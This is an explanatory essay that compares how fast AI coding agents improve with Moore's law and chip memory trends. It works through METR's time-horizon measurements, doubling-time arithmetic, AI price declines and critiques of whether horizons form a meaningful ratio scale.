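# Has Any Earlier Technology Improved as Fast as AI Coding Tools? Comparing AI with Processor Chips, Memory and Other Fast-Improving Technologies

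## The claim and the units it needs

An AI coding tool is a language model used to write and change software. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a text, and because code is text, it can write programs too. The model now usually works as an agent, which means that a second program, called the scaffold, lets it open files, run commands and tests, read the errors and try again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this change at the company, which makes the model Claude. From 2023 to 2025, its staff asked chatbots for snippets of code and copied them into a text editor. In 2025 and 2026, agents began to write and edit whole files. Agents now also run the code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents.

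To convey how fast this went, people usually cite Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. The engineer Gordon Moore first put that interval at one year and later at about two. Most of those components are transistors, microscopic switches in which a small voltage at one contact determines whether current flows between two others. A processor calculates using billions of these switches acting on one another, while a memory chip only has to hold data. DRAM, the main working memory of a computer, stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor and loses it when the power goes off. Flash memory, used in phones and solid-state drives, keeps its contents without power.

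The claim is that AI coding tools are improving faster than chips did under Moore's law or, in its stronger form, faster than any earlier technology. The claim has several versions, which don't all measure the same thing.

### The claim as its makers state it

The best-known version comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. On 19 March 2025 it announced that the length of the tasks AI systems can do was doubling about every seven months, which it called "a kind of 'Moore's Law for AI agents'" (METR, 2025). The length of a task is the working time a skilled human needs to complete it. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster takes eight hours. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a stated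 probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the announcement, puts the doubling time at 207 days for models released since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days.

METR's phrase likened one steady doubling to another, without asserting that AI was improving faster. Readers infer that by comparing seven months with Moore's two years. METR's announcement was also less precise than the slogan that came out of it. METR was "fairly confident" only of one to four doublings a year, which is anything from a twofold to a sixteenfold increase. AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*, a popular explainer last updated in March 2026, repeats the seven-month figure and adds that horizons doubled every four months in 2024 and 2025. The newest figure from METR's staff, in *AI R&D-relevant model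 capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is a doubling about every 3.6 months.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the comparison with chips outright, and he made it about price. In Altman's *Three Observations*, an essay of 9 February 2025, he wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, while Moore's law "changed the world at 2x every 18 months; this is unbelievably stronger." (Whether his figures hold is a matter of measurement, which has to wait.)

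Others have put different numbers on the price claim. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, told a trade fair in March 2026 that the cost of running a state-of-the-art model had dropped 100-fold in 18 months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Chairman Said AI Model Costs Fell 100-Fold in 18 Months* (2026). Roodman and Bye (2026) make the boldest version of the claim, which is also among the most careful, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They calculated for the research group Epoch AI how the lowest price of reaching a given score on a benchmark had changed. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. One of those they used, GPQA Diamond, is a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at doctoral level. They found that the price had fallen 13-fold a year, which "seems to be" faster than for any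 other transformative technology.

Their five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so the boldest version of the claim isn't specifically about coding. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, does include software engineering benchmarks and finds a five- to tenfold fall each year.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) already made this comparison. It reported that the computation needed to train an AI model for certain much-studied tasks was falling exponentially, and faster than Moore's law.

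### Doubling time and annual factor

These statements express rates of improvement as months per doubling, multiples per year or multiples per 18 months, so comparing them requires a common unit.

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time, as savings do at a fixed rate of interest. It takes the same time to double from 1 to 2 as from 1,000 to 2,000, and that time is called its doubling time. The doubling time equals the elapsed time divided by the number of doublings. For example, the 2020 efficiency study reports that integrated circuits had 64 transistors when Moore first wrote about them in 1965, and that the iPhone 11, which went on sale in 2019, has 8.5 billion. The number of transistors grew about 133 million times, which is 27 doublings in 54 years, or a doubling time of two years.

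The annual factor is the number by which the quantity multiplies in a year. With the doubling time T in months,

annual factor = 2^(12/T), and in the other direction T = 12 / log₂(annual factor).

A quantity that doubles every seven months doubles about 1.71 times a year (12/7), so it grows about 3.3-fold a year (2^1.71). Altman's tenfold a year is about 3.32 doublings, which gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months (12/3.32).

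| Doubling time | Annual factor | Growth over five years | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41 | 5.7-fold | Moore's law, later form |
| 18 months | 1.59 | 10-fold | Moore's law as Altman states it |
| 12 months | 2 | 32-fold | Moore's law, first form |
| 7 months | 3.3 | 380-fold | Time horizons, Kwa and colleagues |
| 3.6 months | 10 | about 100,000-fold | Time horizons, Kinniment and colleagues; AI prices, Altman |

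Small differences in the first column become very large ones in the third. This is true of Moore's law too. Over ten years, doubling every 18 months gives a 102-fold increase, while doubling every 24 months gives a 32-fold increase, so the choice of version partly determines the result of the comparison.

An annual factor of 3.3 is growth of 230%, because the original 100% doesn't count as growth. For a falling price, the annual factor is calculated from the share of the price that remains. Roodman and Bye also express their 13-fold annual fall as 47% per quarter. At that rate, 53% of the price remains after one quarter and 0.53 to the fourth power, or about 8%, remains after four. One divided by that is roughly 13. The formula for doubling time also gives the halving time of a price. Taylor's 100-fold fall in 18 months is about 21-fold a year, or a halving every 2.7 months.

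"Times as fast" is even more ambiguous, as Altman's two rates show. The doubling time is 3.6 months for AI prices and 18 months for Moore's law, which makes AI five times as fast. The annual factors are 10 and 1.59, a ratio of 6.3. After five years AI prices would have changed 100,000-fold and chips tenfold, a ratio of 10,000. All three ratios are correct, but the ratio of doubling times is the better measure of relative speed because it is the only one that stays the same over any period. Roodman and Bye also appear to use it when they write that AI is getting cheaper six times faster than computing and 18 times faster than lithium batteries. If they were comparing annual factors instead, dividing AI's factor of 13 by 18 would give batteries a factor below one, meaning that batteries had become more expensive. Comparing doubling times implies that battery prices fell by about 13% a year,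 which is plausible.

### Performance, price and inputs

The two claims in the bottom row of the table have the same rate, but one is about what the best models can do and the other is about what a fixed level of ability costs. Claims about the speed of AI mix these two quantities, and often add the inputs, meaning the money, computing and people that go into making the models.

The time horizon tracks the best performance available. It ignores cost, so a model that does longer tasks at ten times the cost still counts as an advance. *The Price of Progress* argues that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has only been possible with more costly models, and that benchmark scores may therefore give a distorted picture of how much performance a dollar buys.

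The price of a fixed level of performance tracks how fast an existing ability gets cheaper and leaves out the frontier. It can fall while the price of the best model rises, as happened at OpenAI in 2026. In March the company's flagship, GPT-5.4, cost $2.50 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output, a token being a word or a piece of one. In June the programmer Willison (2026) recorded the prices of its successors, which were $5 and $30 for the new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and $1 and $6 for the smallest model, Luna. At the end of July OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced a cut of 80% for Luna, to $0.20 and $1.20. Within a few months the price of the best model had doubled, while Luna, as the newsletter Latent Space pointed out, now had the same score as GPT-5.4 at about a thirteenth of the price per token. The saving on a whole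 job is smaller if the small model needs more tokens to finish it. A claim that "AI prices" rose or fell over those months is therefore unclear unless it specifies which price. Taylor's "state-of-the-art model" is unclear in the same way, because what counts as state of the art changed during his 18 months.

The inputs to AI development are also growing quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies computing, algorithmic advances and data as the drivers of progress. It estimates that training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is growing about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year.

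The easiest mistake to make is probably comparing an input with a measure of efficiency. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes Moore's law as a doubling in the efficiency of microprocessors every two years, and reports that the computing used to train leading AI systems has doubled every six months, a pace that "has far outstripped" those gains. Both rates may be right. They amount to annual factors of 1.41 and 4, but the first measures how much more a chip does, while the second measures how much computing developers chose to use, which also depends on how many chips they used and how long they ran them. If a dollar buys 1.41 times as much computing each year, the remaining factor of about 2.8 (4 divided by 1.41) has to come from something other than better chips, mostly bigger budgets and longer training runs. The growth of training compute is important for explaining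 why AI advanced, but it isn't evidence that AI is a faster-improving technology than the chip.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares the doubling times of a range of AI measures with Moore's law in one chart. It clearly labels the measures as technical performance, research and development, or investment, and concludes that multiple measures in these groups grow faster than Moore's law. But investment growing faster than the number of transistors on a chip reflects how keen investors are, and it shouldn't count as further evidence alongside the time horizon.

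Chips have the same three kinds of quantity: what the best chip can do, what a transistor or a calculation costs, and what the industry spends to get there. These don't always improve together either. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) compares two of Nvidia's leading AI chips, the A100 and the H100, which came out about three years apart. The number of transistors per unit of area rose by 50%, equivalent to doubling about every five years, while the price per transistor went up. Altman's falling price compares well with either figure, but only the price per transistor is a like-for-like comparison, because both are prices.

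A fair test of the claim therefore compares performance with performance and price with price. It starts with how fast AI coding tools improve on both measures, and whether a time horizon can be compared with a transistor count, since a model with twice the horizon isn't obviously twice as good. It then needs the records of processor and memory chips, including their fastest periods. A wider survey of how fast technologies usually improve shows whether chips were unusual, and helps in the search for any earlier technology that improved as fast as AI does now. The next step is to separate how much of each trend came from better technology and how much from greater spending. People also act on these rates, so it matters how accurately similar trends have predicted the future, and what changed in practice when a fast trend continued. All of this is needed to judge which versions of the claim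 the evidence supports.

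## Measuring how fast AI coding tools improve

Benchmark scores can't keep doubling the way transistor counts can, because they stop at 100%. A model that goes from passing 45% of the tasks to passing 90% has doubled its score and can't double it again. METR avoided this ceiling by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete, in hours of human work. This measure, called the time horizon, can keep doubling as long as METR can find tasks long enough to test it, which had become difficult by 2026.

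### From timed people to a doubling time

Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks and timed people on most of them. Sixty-six tasks take between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 are software tasks that take one minute to 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, made more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives one slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For example, attempts of one hour and four hours have a geometric mean of two hours, whereas their ordinary average is two and a half. The researchers had to estimate the times for 21 tasks themselves.

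These professionals had little background knowledge of the code they were working on. When METR compared repair times on its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At those ratios, a "two-hour task" might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. This gap greatly affects what a two-hour horizon means in an office, but it would distort the doubling time only if it differed between long and short tasks.

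The models then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. In a slightly rearranged version of the formula that METR (2026) gives in a check of its own modelling, the chance p that a model completes a task of length t is

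p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. For each model, METR finds the h and β that make that model's observed successes and failures most probable.

For example, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as the forum commenter tdko noted at the time. Putting 25 minutes, 137 minutes and 80% into the formula gives (25/137)^β = 1/4, so β is about 0.81. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 completes 89% of ten-minute tasks, 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. Each time the task length doubles, the odds of success fall by 43%.

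A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR estimates the rate of improvement by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. Steady doubling appears as a straight line because each doubling adds the same amount to the logarithm, and the slope gives the doubling time. Two models are enough for a rough estimate. GPT-2, from February 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes, which is 3,300 times as long. That makes 11.7 doublings in 2,253 days,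 or one every 193 days. The line fitted to all the models gives METR's published doubling time of 207 days, which is a little longer because o3 lies above the trend. METR also tried fitting linear and hyperbolic growth, and the exponential fitted much better than either.

### From seven months to under four

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, but the recent trend looked much faster than the old one.

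| Estimate published | Models covered | Doubling time | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (6.8 months) | 3.4 |
| January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days (6.5 months) | 3.6 |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9 |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17 |
| November 2026 | newest estimate | about 3.6 months | 10 |

Part of the speed-up in January came from the change of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time was 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. This made the trend line steeper, though the models were the same. METR thinks the new set is better but acknowledges that it probably measures a slightly different trend.

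Rates for short periods are also unstable because a single year has few leading models. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, whereas Kwa and colleagues had estimated 143 days from the 2024 models. Still, all these estimates are faster than the long-run rate, and the choice of tasks alone seems unlikely to explain that. Another analysis of the January data, *METR Time Horizons*, put growth at roughly threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since.

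The figure of 3.6 months comes from November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues reported results for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, which is more than three eight-hour working days, though some news reports rounded it up to a working week. The figures of 7, 4.3 and 3.6 months don't show a steadily accelerating trend. The newest rate is faster than January's figure for models since 2023 but slower than January's figure for models since 2024, so it isn't evidence that growth was still speeding up in 2026. It does show that the familiar figure of seven months had become far too slow to describe the current pace.

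Two data points give a rough check on the 3.6-month doubling time. The best time horizon rose from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. If it had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached 47 hours.

The two results differ mainly because the fitted line uses every leading model and doesn't have to pass through the first or the last. The two-point check uses only those two models, so an error in either one directly changes the result. The one-hour model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which METR's January estimate was 60 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 32 to 106. Starting from 32 minutes gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, and starting from 106 minutes gives 5.1. The dates are approximate too, because the check uses the months when METR published its results, March 2025 and November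 2026, while METR's line uses release dates. The one-hour figure also came from the older tasks and the 27-hour figure from the new ones. Given all this, the two-point result of 4.2 months agrees reasonably well with the fitted 3.6.

### How precise a single horizon is

The growth rate is better established than the horizon of any particular model. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 13 months of progress at the newest rate.

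METR obtains such intervals by recalculating the horizon thousands of times, each time on a random redraw of the tasks and attempts. This works well when a model passes many tasks and fails many others, but Opus 4.6 failed too few. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software tasks in the set with estimated human times of more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. If a redraw leaves out most of the long tasks it failed, little remains to pull the curve down, and the curve crosses 50% at a task length far beyond any in the set. None of the tasks took longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of any task METR had tested.

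The human times are also uncertain. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. METR calculates that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. With errors this large, the times for the tasks listed as longest are likely to be overestimates, which raises the measured horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by around 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

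Without the publicly available tasks, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, largely because the model did very well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

By spring, the old set had few tasks long enough to test the strongest models. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November tasks extend the range, but *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the times people need to complete them are mostly estimates,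 so the 27-hour figure is rough.

The doubling time is more reliable because many errors affect all the models together. If the tasks in one draw happen to be easy, every horizon rises and the slope barely changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried several ways of treating human times, and each changed the doubling time by less than 10%. On a separate question from how precisely METR measures the horizon, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) conclude in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a tenfold increase doesn't mean the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

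### The 80% horizon

A 50% success rate is a low standard for a tool that people want to rely on, so METR also calculates the horizon at 80% success. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but grew almost exactly as fast, doubling every 204 days.

Some later figures fit this less well. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's corrected time horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as about 55 minutes at a 50% success rate and 20 minutes at 80%. For Opus 4.6, a year later, they were about 12 hours and a little over one hour. The 50% horizon grew about 13-fold between the two models, but the 80% horizon grew only three- or fourfold. If that pattern were general, the tools would have become reliable much more slowly than the headline trend implies.

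The gap between growth in the 50% horizon and growth in the 80% horizon may come mostly from the logistic curve used to estimate them. METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this is strictly better than the model's real performance, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures make the best-fitting curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. Without those failures, the gap would be smaller, with growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 of about tenfold at 50% and sixfold at 80%.

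METR also fitted a version in which all models share the same β, and it predicted results on unseen tasks better than the other versions METR tried. With a shared β, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both must double at the same rate. This supports using a single doubling time for both, though the evidence is weakest for the newest models, where it matters most. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

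### Other measures of performance

In 2025 METR estimated horizons on nine benchmarks besides its own tasks, in areas such as mathematics, science and the use of ordinary computer programs. The median doubling time was about four months, with a range from 2.5 to 17 months. The slowest was close to the 18 months that Altman uses for Moore's law, so improvement wasn't fast in every area. The horizons themselves also differed enormously between areas. METR expects that they would vary by several orders of magnitude (powers of ten) across all economically valuable work.

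Kwa and colleagues also estimated time horizons from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real faults in open-source software. A model gets a description of the fault and the project's code, and automatic tests check its repair. On this benchmark, horizons doubled about every 70 days, roughly half the 143 days that METR's own tasks gave for 2024 models. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the time labels, which estimate how long an engineer who already knows the code would need. An outsider might take longer than that on the easier repairs. If so, the calculated horizons are too short for the weaker models, which makes later growth look faster than it was.

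Scores on SWE-bench Verified leveled off as models approached the top of the benchmark. The best score was about 64% in April 2025 and 75% in August, according to tdko. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 that November and 80.8% for Opus 4.6 the following February. But between those two models, the horizon on METR's tasks rose from about five hours to about twelve. The last unsolved tasks in a benchmark are often unusually hard or have faulty tests, so a flat score near the top is very weak evidence that models have stopped improving.

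Epoch AI designed its Epoch Capabilities Index to combine scores from dozens of benchmarks, so that new benchmarks can take over as models approach the maximum score on old ones. It uses the pattern of scores to estimate how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is, much as examiners put different exams on one scale. In December 2025 Epoch AI reported that the best score on the index had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year since. The index has no natural zero, so its points can't give a doubling time or be compared directly with Moore's law. They can show whether AI progress sped up, and both the index and METR's data indicate that it did.

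It is less clear how widely this applies. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have targeted these areas, partly because computers can check answers automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries things and is rewarded for results). A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models no external tools and has only about a year of data from before models learned to reason at length, so it could easily have missed a change. These results fit the narrower claim about coding tools fairly well but are weaker evidence for claims about AI in general.

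The newest evidence of acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Progress on AECI, an index of benchmark scores, had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a wide interval for that figure, roughly 1.3 to 3 times the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't examine the case in full. METR's public time horizons don't clearly show a change of this size over the same months, but intervals as wide as those for Opus 4.6 might hide one.

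### The price of a fixed level of ability

How fast the lowest price of reaching a given score falls depends heavily on the benchmark and the score. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) found falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. At the slowest of these rates, the price halves in nearly four months, and at the fastest, in about five weeks. The price of matching GPT-4 on the science exam GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls were also the most recent, so they were measured over the shortest periods.

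Later studies estimate a slower fall in price. Roodman and Bye's estimate of a 13-fold fall per year means that the price halves every 3.2 months, and the five- to tenfold fall in *The Price of Progress* means that it halves every 3.6 to 5.2 months. The estimates probably differ partly because the studies define price differently. Epoch AI's 2025 figures use the price per token, whereas *The Price of Progress* uses the cost of running the whole benchmark. Newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the cost of a task falls more slowly than the price of a token. The cost of the whole task is more useful for judging coding tools, since an agent may use millions of tokens on one job. *The Price of Progress* has the best available estimate for coding because it measures that cost and includes software engineering benchmarks.

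Altman's figure of tenfold a year is at the upper end of that range and a little below Roodman and Bye's. OpenAI's list prices, in dollars per million tokens, don't support the example he gave in *Three Observations*, that the price per token dropped about 150-fold from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024.

| Model | Date of price | Input | Output | Fall since GPT-4 (input, output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
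| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | $60 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 | $15 | 6-fold, 4-fold |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.60 | 200-fold, 100-fold |
| GPT-4o, updated version | August 2024 | $2.50 | $10 | 12-fold, 6-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | $0.20 | $1.20 | 150-fold, 50-fold |

Between the two models that Altman names, the price fell four- to sixfold in 14 months. The largest fall comes from comparing the version of GPT-4 for long documents, at $60 for input and $120 for output, with the cheaper GPT-4o of August 2024. Even that gives only a 24-fold fall for input and 12-fold for output. He may have been thinking of GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, since 150 is exactly halfway between its price falls for input and output. But it wasn't clearly equal to GPT-4. It scored 82% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 86% for GPT-4, although it did better on some other tests,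 including one of short programming problems.

Even in the corrected example, the price fell quickly. It dropped four- to sixfold in 14 months, which is 3.3- to 4.6-fold a year, or a halving every five to seven months. GPT-4o was also a better model than GPT-4, so the price of GPT-4's level of ability fell by more than the list prices did.

The 2026 prices have the same limitation. Luna's input price is 1/150 of GPT-4's, but that fall took 40 months. Over that period, list prices fell only 3.2- to 4.5-fold a year, while the models became much more capable. Luna even costs more per token than GPT-4o mini did two years earlier, so all the improvement between those two small models was in what they can do.

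Comparing models of equal ability gives a very different rate. After the July price cut, Luna matched GPT-5.4 at about a thirteenth of the price, about five months after GPT-5.4 came out. At that rate, the price of equal ability halves about every six weeks and would fall more than 400-fold in a year. There is little reason to expect this to continue, because the July cut accounts for much of the fall. Companies can change their prices suddenly in either direction, so estimates over several years and many models are a safer guide than any two list prices.

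## Checking that the AI measure can be set beside a chip measure

Time horizons and transistor counts both have doubling times, but a doubling time is only informative if "twice as much" means something on the scale used. Water at 20 °C isn't twice as hot as water at 10 °C, because zero on the Celsius scale is just the point where water freezes. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at the lowest possible temperature, the same readings are 293 and 283, a difference of 3.5%. A scale like Kelvin, with equal units and a true zero, is called a ratio scale. Celsius has equal units but no true zero, so we can use it to say how many degrees warmer one thing is than another, but not how many times as hot.

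A transistor count is a simple example of a ratio scale. Zero means no transistors, every transistor adds the same amount to the count, and the result doesn't depend on who does the counting. Price per bit of memory is also a ratio scale, since it divides dollars by bits and both have a true zero.

The time horizon is measured in minutes of skilled human work, so, as with transistor counts, one value can be twice another: four hours of work is twice two hours. But transistors can be counted directly, while METR's horizon is a statistical estimate. Nguyen and Fithian draw this contrast with Moore's law and note that other people can criticise and improve the estimate. The bigger problem is that people who quote a doubled horizon often mean that AI has become twice as capable. That claim needs a ratio scale of ability, which a ratio scale of working time may not provide.

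### Does the exponential come from AI or from human working time?

Gregory Lewis, one of the critics whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, argued in August 2026 that no existing measure of AI provides such a scale. His case against the horizon starts with the raw test score, the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. The logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with that score, and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a score about six percentage points higher.

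The design of the test largely explains why each doubling of the horizon adds about six points to the score. METR's tasks run from one second to 30 hours, a range of 16.7 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each would hold 6% of them, and a model that doubled its horizon would gain roughly that share. A horizon that doubles every seven months therefore corresponds to a score that rises by about 10 points a year, and the newest rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, corresponds to about 20 points a year. The same results show exponential growth when plotted as horizons, and a straight line that became steeper when plotted as scores.

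Lewis then suggests why human times might produce an exponential whatever AI does. The time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty, while more skill divides that time by a constant factor. In symbols, with difficulty and skill in units that each correspond to one doubling of time,

log₂(human time) = difficulty − human skill.

Suppose that the difficulty of the tasks AI models can handle rises by the same amount each year, and that the time humans need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. The human time for the hardest tasks the models can do would then keep doubling, even though their progress in difficulty is linear. The exponential growth would come from the relationship between human time and difficulty, and it would appear in a chart of any steadily improving solver.

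Studies of how long people take to answer test questions support the first step. The times usually follow a lognormal distribution, in which differences between people act as multipliers. METR also modelled the variation between people as a multiplier and got a reasonable fit to its timings, with 80% of single attempts within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The maintainers who repaired METR's software 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors presumably weren't that many times better at programming.

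Lewis's most striking example compares two models that Anthropic released two and a half months apart. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute gain between them would be a larger advance than the 293 minutes gained from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He concedes that this comparison may be unfair, because the horizon for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain and the gain on the 80% horizon is only about 40% as large as everything before it. But he gets the same odd result for the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, at both success rates and with less uncertain numbers.

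But any quantity that more than doubles will give this result. A chip with two and a half times as many transistors as its predecessor has also gained more transistors than all earlier designs had gained since the first one, which seems unremarkable because we are only counting transistors. The example is a good argument against treating the horizon as a measure of ability, but not against using the doubling time to describe how task lengths have grown.

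### Time as the price of labour

Lewis thinks it helps only a little to treat the horizon as a measure of usefulness instead of intelligence. The argument for doing so is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a tool that can take on tasks twice as long might fairly count as twice as useful, even if it isn't twice as intelligent. But while the best horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of software engineers found effects on their speed that ranged from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up, the latter with many caveats. The horizon can also miss gains in usefulness, since it showed no jump when agents became good enough that some programmers stopped writing code by hand.

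METR's January 2026 list of limitations includes a more direct test of the reply. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between what a job paid and how often a model succeeded at it. Pay should be a decent stand-in for an engineer's hours, and METR couldn't explain the result. METR also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. A model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so a person will need longer to fix each failure. Some work is also worth handing to a model only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are serious or hard to spot.

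Doubling the horizon can still have an exact meaning without referring to wages or intelligence. In METR's formula, the odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β, where h is the horizon. With GPT-5's β of 0.81, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success on every task by 1.75. Odds are on a ratio scale because they have a true zero and doubling them has a definite meaning. At the newest rate, with the horizon doubling every 3.6 months, the odds on a fixed task would double every 4.4 months (3.6 divided by 0.81).

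Another curve is simpler to interpret. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's curve with one in which success falls exponentially with the time a person needs for the task, as it would if the model had the same chance of going wrong in each further minute of work. Under that curve, doubling the horizon means halving the failure rate per minute. On Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems, the two curves ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of comparable size. But the study treats a horizon as a summary of results on one benchmark, not a fixed property of the model, because it depends on the kind of task and on the people who supplied the times. Both interpretations also depend on the curve being right at every task length.

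### Equal multiples and unequal steps

Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026, using the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of the time a person needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a single curve for all models that could rise steeply in some places and barely at all in others. The fitted curve was close to METR's straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, the time a person needs is a poor guide to how hard the task is for a model. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

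On all 12 measures of predictive accuracy, the flexible curve did better than a version of METR's formula that used one β for all models. The gain came largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and some of their corrected horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The curves nearly coincided for the strongest models, so the flat stretch affects estimates of past progress more than estimates of the current rate.

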